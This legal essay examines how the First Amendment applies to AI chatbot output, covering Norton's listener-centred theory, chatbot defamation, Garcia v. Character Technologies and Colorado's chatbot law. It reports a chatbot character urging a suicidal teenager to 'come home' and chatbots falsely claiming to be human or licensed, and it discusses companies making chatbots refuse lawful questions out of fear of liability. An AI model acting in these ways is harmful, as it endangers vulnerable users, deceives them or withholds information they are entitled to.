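If a newspaper reporter had written the sentence, the treasurer would have to prove "actual malice". Grimmelmann explains in *The Defamation Machine* that this means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The speaker need not have acted out of spite. The Supreme Court adopted the rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama official sued over an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and got some details wrong. A reporter who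 had carelessly confused two men with the same name would probably win.

The same rule could make the case against a chatbot impossible, because if the chatbot doesn't know anything, it can't know that the sentence is false, however often it makes such mistakes. Norton's 2026 position removes this obstacle, but the treasurer still needs a legal basis for his claim. Jane Bambauer has explored negligence and Nina Brown product liability, in two articles that Jotwell reviewed together. Under negligence, he would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Product liability doesn't require fault, as the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains, so he would instead have to show that a defect in the product harmed him. Either approach would be consistent with Norton's reasoning.

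Not everyone would give up the human rule for AI. Sunstein, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Have the Right to Freedom of Speech?*, starts from the principle that speech which is unprotected when it comes from people is also unprotected when it comes from AI, including libel, "subject to the appropriate constitutional standards". Norton would go further, since the treasurer could win against the chatbot even if he would lose against a reporter who wrote the same sentence. That is defensible if she is right about the purpose of the rule, because nobody can frighten a chatbot into silence or wrong it by punishing an honest mistake.

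Norton's argument applies less neatly to the treasurer than to the voter. Her abstract is about danger to human users, and the treasurer never used the chatbot. The voter has an interest in accurate information, but the treasurer may lose his job. A listener-centred theory can explain why the false sentence deserves little protection, but the treasurer's claim to compensation has to come from defamation law, which protects people outside the conversation.

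If the company is the speaker, as Amazon wanted for Alexa, the mental state requirement applies again, and the treasurer has to find a person who had the required state of mind. In *Sullivan*, news stories in the *Times*'s own files contradicted the advertisement. The Court said this didn't prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to know. By the same logic, accurate reports about the treasurer somewhere in the training data wouldn't show that anybody at the company knew the truth. No employee read the accusation before the voter did. The treasurer has a stronger case if he sends the company proof of the error and it lets the chatbot keep repeating the accusation. Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is fairly hopeful for such plaintiffs, because people and corporate publishers create and curate the systems.

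Norton's claim that AI output raises no worry about chilled speech is also weaker because the company that pays the damages fears them, even if the chatbot doesn't. If the company had to pay for every false accusation, it might make the chatbot refuse all questions about crimes by officials. Voters would then lose true answers about treasurers who embezzled, a loss that matters under a theory built on listeners' interests. Officials could also sue over small errors in critical but mostly accurate answers, much as Alabama's officials did. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* accepts that chatbots' speech can lead to liability but warns against using tort law to punish disfavoured messages.

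A company loses very little money by refusing a few risky questions, because it earns its money from the whole service. The profit motive may therefore not keep it answering those questions, even though the Supreme Court has assumed that profit keeps advertisers speaking. A negligence standard, or a duty to correct errors after notice, would reduce the pressure to refuse, since a careful company would not be liable for every mistake. This seems the best way to combine Norton's rejection of the mental state requirement with her concern for listeners.

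### Is commercial speech law too confused to copy?

Norton contrasts rules about mental states with commercial speech doctrine, which applies whether or not the speaker is human. If a chatbot's ad falsely claims that a pill cures arthritis, government can ban the claim regardless of who or what wrote it. In the 2026 abstract, she uses the doctrine to show that First Amendment coverage needn't stop government from protecting users from grave harm.

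Ann Bartow had already objected to this model in her Jotwell review of the 2017 article. She called the regulation of commercial speech "a thorny, confusing doctrinal morass" and complained that the co-authors didn't explain why courts would do better with AI. The law on warnings supports her. Lamo and Calo describe how two federal appeals courts disagreed about graphic warnings on cigarette packets. One treated them as permissible information, while the other saw an attempt to make tobacco companies preach against smoking. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) goes further, arguing that the heightened protection of commercial speech rests on dubious precedents.

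Norton conceded much of this in 2018. She wrote that the doctrine began as protection for consumers, but that companies increasingly use it to attack laws that protect consumers, such as privacy laws that limit the use of personal information for marketing. She hoped, though with little argument, that robotic speech might bring courts back to the original purpose. This partly answers Bartow, because Norton wants to copy the doctrine's purpose, not everything courts have done with it. But the courts that let companies use the doctrine against consumer protection laws would also decide the AI cases, and AI companies have the same reasons to seek such rulings.

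Another difficulty is that commercial speech doctrine applies to most chatbot answers only by analogy, which a judge can reject. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A chatbot does this when it recommends a sponsor's mattress, but not when it explains the Reformation or accuses a treasurer. This is true even if the user pays for a subscription, just as news doesn't become advertising because the newspaper costs money. Barthold (2026) contends in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current proposals to regulate AI are content-based restrictions that fail strict scrutiny.

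In *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment*, Cheong (2026) reaches a result close to Norton's without using commercial speech law. Cheong classes most chatbot providers as organisations that manage discourse without a viewpoint of their own, and concludes that rules requiring transparency and harm mitigation don't burden their expressive freedom. This approach avoids the morass Bartow describes, but it works poorly for a company that deliberately builds a chatbot with a political outlook.

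### When the government uses AI to speak

Government may generally choose its own message, and Norton notes in the 2026 abstract that this rule, too, mostly applies whether or not the governmental speaker is human. As governments use generative AI more, she wants a listener-centred version of the rule. Because governments have to speak and the public often benefits when they do, this version would restrain only the small but important part of their speech that interferes with people's exercise of their constitutional rights.

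A city chatbot that reminds residents to recycle raises no problem. But if it falsely told people planning a lawful march that the police would arrest them, it could keep them at home as effectively as an official's threat. Long before chatbots, Norton called the government speech doctrine incomplete. In remarks published by the University of Colorado Boulder, she said that, outside some limits on religious speech, the Supreme Court had not addressed how the government's own speech might threaten other constitutional values.

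AI makes the gap more serious because a city can send every resident a different message without any official reading the messages. If the marchers had to prove that an official meant to frighten them, the city could escape responsibility by having AI write the messages. Norton's reasoning about culpable mental states suggests that a court should instead consider the message's effect on the people who received it.

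## What does Norton's approach imply for today's chatbot laws and lawsuits?

Norton's 2026 abstract, on Legal Theory Blog, mentions no current statute or lawsuit. Applying her approach to the Florida lawsuit and the Colorado law discussed here means inferring from her published work, not reporting her opinions. This distinction is especially important for Colorado, because she is a deputy solicitor general under the attorney general who is drafting rules for the law.

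### Garcia v. Character Technologies

After a 14-year-old boy killed himself, his mother sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida. The company runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI characters, and the boy had been talking to one based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) reports that in their last conversation before his death, the boy asked what the character would say if he told it he could come home right now, and it urged him to.

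The claims included product liability, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The company asked the judge to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, its main arguments were that the character's words were speech that didn't fall into any unprotected category, such as incitement, and that a win for the mother would violate its users' right to receive that speech, partly because she wanted a court order changing how the chatbot worked.

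On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to go ahead. She dismissed the emotional distress claim because the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough, Reason reports, but she refused to dismiss the rest on First Amendment grounds. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. Conway replied that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Courthouse News reports. She was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech "at this stage". She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett had asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

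Conway also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as the Free Speech Center reports. This is odd because she put off deciding whether the chatbot's output is speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that if a model's output isn't speech, its users have no speech right to receive it. On that view, the right Conway recognised doesn't help the company until a court decides whether the output is speech.

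Norton's reasoning avoids this problem because she starts from the users' interest in the words, so a court wouldn't first have to find a human choice behind each sentence. She would therefore reject the test Conway took from Barrett. But she could accept the outcome, because First Amendment coverage doesn't end a lawsuit. The court would then ask whether holding the company liable protects the people who use its chatbot.

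The mother might still have lost at that point. Norton's argument about culpable mental states applies to speech that would otherwise be unprotected, such as a false accusation. A character's plea to come home isn't a false accusation or an advertisement, and would be hard to call incitement even if nobody had to prove intent. Norton's 2021 work on manipulation offers a better argument, that the company designed the app to make children attached to its characters. The company chose that design, regardless of who or what chose the words. Ordinary tort law would still be an obstacle because, as Barthold notes, it generally doesn't make one person liable for another's suicide unless they have a special relationship.

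FIRE, a free speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that Conway broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately, and the case settled "without a definitive answer" (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Barthold lists two other 2025 decisions that relied on Barrett's concurrence, one from a federal appeals court and one from a North Carolina court, but both were about social media. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, and its wording leaves her free to change her mind.

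### Where TechFreedom parts from Norton

Barthold, who works for the think tank TechFreedom, considers Conway plainly wrong. Like Norton, he starts with the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a law violated Corliss Lamont's own First Amendment rights by letting the post office hold back a Chinese magazine unless he returned a card saying he wanted it. Barthold reasons that if people have a right to receive foreign propaganda, they also have a right to receive a chatbot's answers, whether or not a human wrote them.

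Norton could accept all of that, but she and Barthold disagree about what government may do. Barthold treats the right to receive information as a right against the government and would apply strict scrutiny to most chatbot rules. Norton would also ask whether the speech harms listeners who know less than the speaker, and would let government protect them if it does.

Barthold and Norton also imagine different listeners. Barthold has in mind a citizen who can weigh an idea and reject it, while Norton's listener is more like a patient whose doctor recommends vinegar for cancer. The same woman may be like that citizen when she asks a chatbot about tax policy and like that patient when she asks it about a lump in her breast. If courts apply strict scrutiny to every rule about content, it is hard for them to account for that difference. Barthold could reply that a government allowed to decide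 which citizens need protection will decide in its own interest, and Norton distrusts officials for the same reason.

Barthold's best precedent against Norton is *Smith v. California* (1959), which he uses against laws that push AI companies to censor their models. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, under an ordinance that applied whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, reasoning that a bookseller who is liable for every book will stock fewer of them, and the public will lose access to lawful ones.

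*Smith* is also a problem for Norton's argument about mental states, although Barthold doesn't discuss it. Norton says that rules about mental states protect human speakers from fear and undeserved blame. But in *Smith*, the Court was protecting readers, who lose just as much when an AI company is the one withholding material for fear of liability. Her best answer is probably that an AI company can test and change its product, whereas a bookseller can only read the books or leave them off the shelf. That answer supports liability for carelessness much better than liability for every mistake.

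Barthold's other argument relies on *Moody*, in which a majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it ranks, labels and removes posts, much as a newspaper editor does. (He concedes that the Court didn't strictly need this point to decide the case, which it sent back to the lower courts.) He argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and set guardrails. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system.

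If Barthold is right, the company is a speaker with its own rights, which would undercut Norton's case for dropping the mental state rules. But the Google episode shows only that a company controls a model's general tendencies. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the reply the boy received, and Salib would say the reply had no speaker.

Barthold answers that Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land either. He thinks a human choice anywhere in the process is enough if the end product is expressive. The comparison isn't very convincing, because Pollock could look at a finished canvas before he sold it, while no one at an AI company reads a reply before the user does. A company that claims an editor's rights may also find it harder to deny responsibility for what it publishes. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes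 that the defendants in *Garcia* didn't seem to claim to be publishers, which left their First Amendment role unclear.

### Colorado's chatbot law

Norton's approach and Barthold's lead to similar answers on much of Colorado's House Bill 26-1263, which the governor signed on 29 May 2026. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the law applies to publicly available AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation. The version that the House amended in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), exempted customer service bots and video game characters that talk only about the game. Character Technologies had compared its own characters to that kind of video game character. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making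 Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general proposed rules in August, partly to clarify what companies must report each year.

The law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Under the House version, a notice had to appear at the start of each day's first conversation, then either stay on the screen or reappear every three hours. The chatbot also had to disclose that it was AI whenever a user asked. These requirements are close to Norton's 2018 proposal on robotic speech. Disclosure serves the listener's interest in knowing where a message comes from and suppresses almost nothing, though it may spoil a story the user is enjoying.

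The duty to answer truthfully is the easiest part to defend, because a chatbot that claims to be human deceives the person who asked. Barthold accepts that a legislature could conceivably ban such claims. He objects to repeated notices, and calls the hourly ones a Florida bill would require "infantilizing overkill." He also argues that courts should review required disclosures leniently only if they concern a commercial transaction and prevent deception.

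Norton's precedents come from advertising and election campaigns, so they don't clearly support requiring a chatbot to remind users during a fantasy role-play that it is software. Users also wouldn't gain much from the reminder, because people can become attached to a character they know isn't real. The boy in *Garcia* may have known that the queen he was talking to was software.

Companies must also have a protocol that refers users who talk about suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, according to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The listener's interest in this case is staying alive. Healthier Colorado (2026), arguing for the bill, cited a study of young Americans who had asked generative AI for mental health advice, in which more than 40% never got a referral to professional help or crisis resources. That figure doesn't show how many were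 in danger, because people also seek advice about problems such as exam nerves, which may not require a hotline.

None of Norton's models perfectly fits a duty to refer users to a suicide hotline. The referral looks more like a doctor's duty to a patient than a correction to a false advertisement, but the Supreme Court weakened the doctor-patient model in the 2018 pregnancy centre case. Those centres opposed abortion, however, and an AI company is unlikely to have any principled objection to a suicide hotline. A better justification is Norton's more general point in 2026 that First Amendment coverage needn't prevent government from protecting users from grave harm.

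Barthold thinks a referral duty might survive even strict scrutiny, because preventing suicide is a compelling interest and a referral is a narrow way to pursue it. He criticises a similar California law for letting private plaintiffs sue and for encouraging companies to end the conversation. The legislature's summary of the Colorado law mentions no duty to stop talking to a suicidal user, and the House version left enforcement to the attorney general. But that version also set a penalty of $5,000 for each unlawful output, which might lead a cautious company to give the hotline number even to novelists writing about a suicidal character.

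A protocol that looks only for explicit words could also miss the users who most need it. In the last exchange that Barthold reports from *Garcia*, the boy talked about coming home without mentioning suicide. A chatbot would have to connect that remark with what he had said earlier, and the law's value to users depends a good deal on how well companies get their chatbots to do this.

For minors, the law also requires companies to take technically feasible measures to prevent sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. This part comes closest to addressing the harm alleged in *Garcia* and what Norton calls manipulation, but it restricts more speech. The House version included romantic innuendo in what companies must prevent, which might stop a fifteen-year-old from rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot.

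Barthold would test such rules under *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. Norton could distinguish between showing a child a disturbing story and designing a companion to keep the child talking. A ban on innuendo fits that distinction poorly because it covers both the play and the companion.

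### Health advice

House Bill 26-1263 forbids companies to present a chatbot's output as the work of a licensed doctor, lawyer, therapist or dietitian, or as equivalent to it. Norton and Barthold would both support most of this. A false claim to hold a licence is the sort of claim government can already ban under commercial speech doctrine, and Barthold would allow a law against it. Users lose no useful information, since the bill doesn't ban health advice and a chatbot can still explain the symptoms of a stroke.

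The House version applied only to companies that made such claims "knowingly or recklessly". That wording would exempt a company whose chatbot unexpectedly told a user it was a licensed therapist, because no employee would have known. Norton's 2026 argument implies that the First Amendment doesn't require this limit for AI output. The official summary of the enacted law describes the ban without mentioning that limit.

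Since 12 August 2026, a separate Colorado law has prohibited using AI to independently provide therapy to a patient, according to Colorado House Democrats' *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect* (2026). Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) lists exceptions for tools such as journaling, coaching and guided meditation. Norton's professional speech model supports the law to the extent that patients can't judge the treatment they receive. But the law may leave someone who can't afford a therapist with less help. Therapy is also hard to distinguish from sympathetic advice, a problem Barthold raises about a Utah law on mental health chatbots.

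The legal basis for restricting therapy is also uncertain. In October 2025 the Supreme Court heard *Chiles v. Salazar*, a challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy by licensed counsellors. Writing in March 2026, Barthold expected Colorado to lose and thought a loss would strengthen objections to laws that restrict chatbots' expert advice.

A New York bill, S7263, would go much further and bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that could amount to practising medicine, law or several other professions without a licence. Barthold objects that this would hurt poor people most, because they have the fewest alternatives. Norton should agree. A tenant who can't pay a lawyer has a strong interest in an accurate explanation of her eviction notice, and the bill would bar chatbots from explaining it to her, whether or not the explanation was false or harmful.

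### When government objects to a chatbot's politics

In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "destructive" ideology and requires the language models the federal government uses to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Barthold thinks the order might be constitutional because the government is allowed to choose its own message, a principle Norton mostly accepts.

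Applying the same rule to everybody's chatbots would be very different, because officials would be deciding which side of a political argument people could read. Calling the result neutral wouldn't help, since the order names the ideology it opposes. Colorado's referral duty aims to keep users alive, while a general ban on "woke" answers would protect them only from opinions the administration dislikes, and Norton doesn't list exposure to such opinions among her harms. Barthold would also reject the ban, and he asks liberals and conservatives to imagine their opponents writing the list of forbidden answers.

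Some legislators want to remove this protection. A Minnesota bill introduced in March 2026, SF 4114, would amend the state's constitution so that its right to free speech "does not apply to artificial intelligence". The state can't change the federal First Amendment, but a federal court could reach much the same result by holding that chatbot output isn't speech. Anyone who challenged a ban on "woke" answers would then have to persuade the court that some human was speaking, or find an argument outside the First Amendment.
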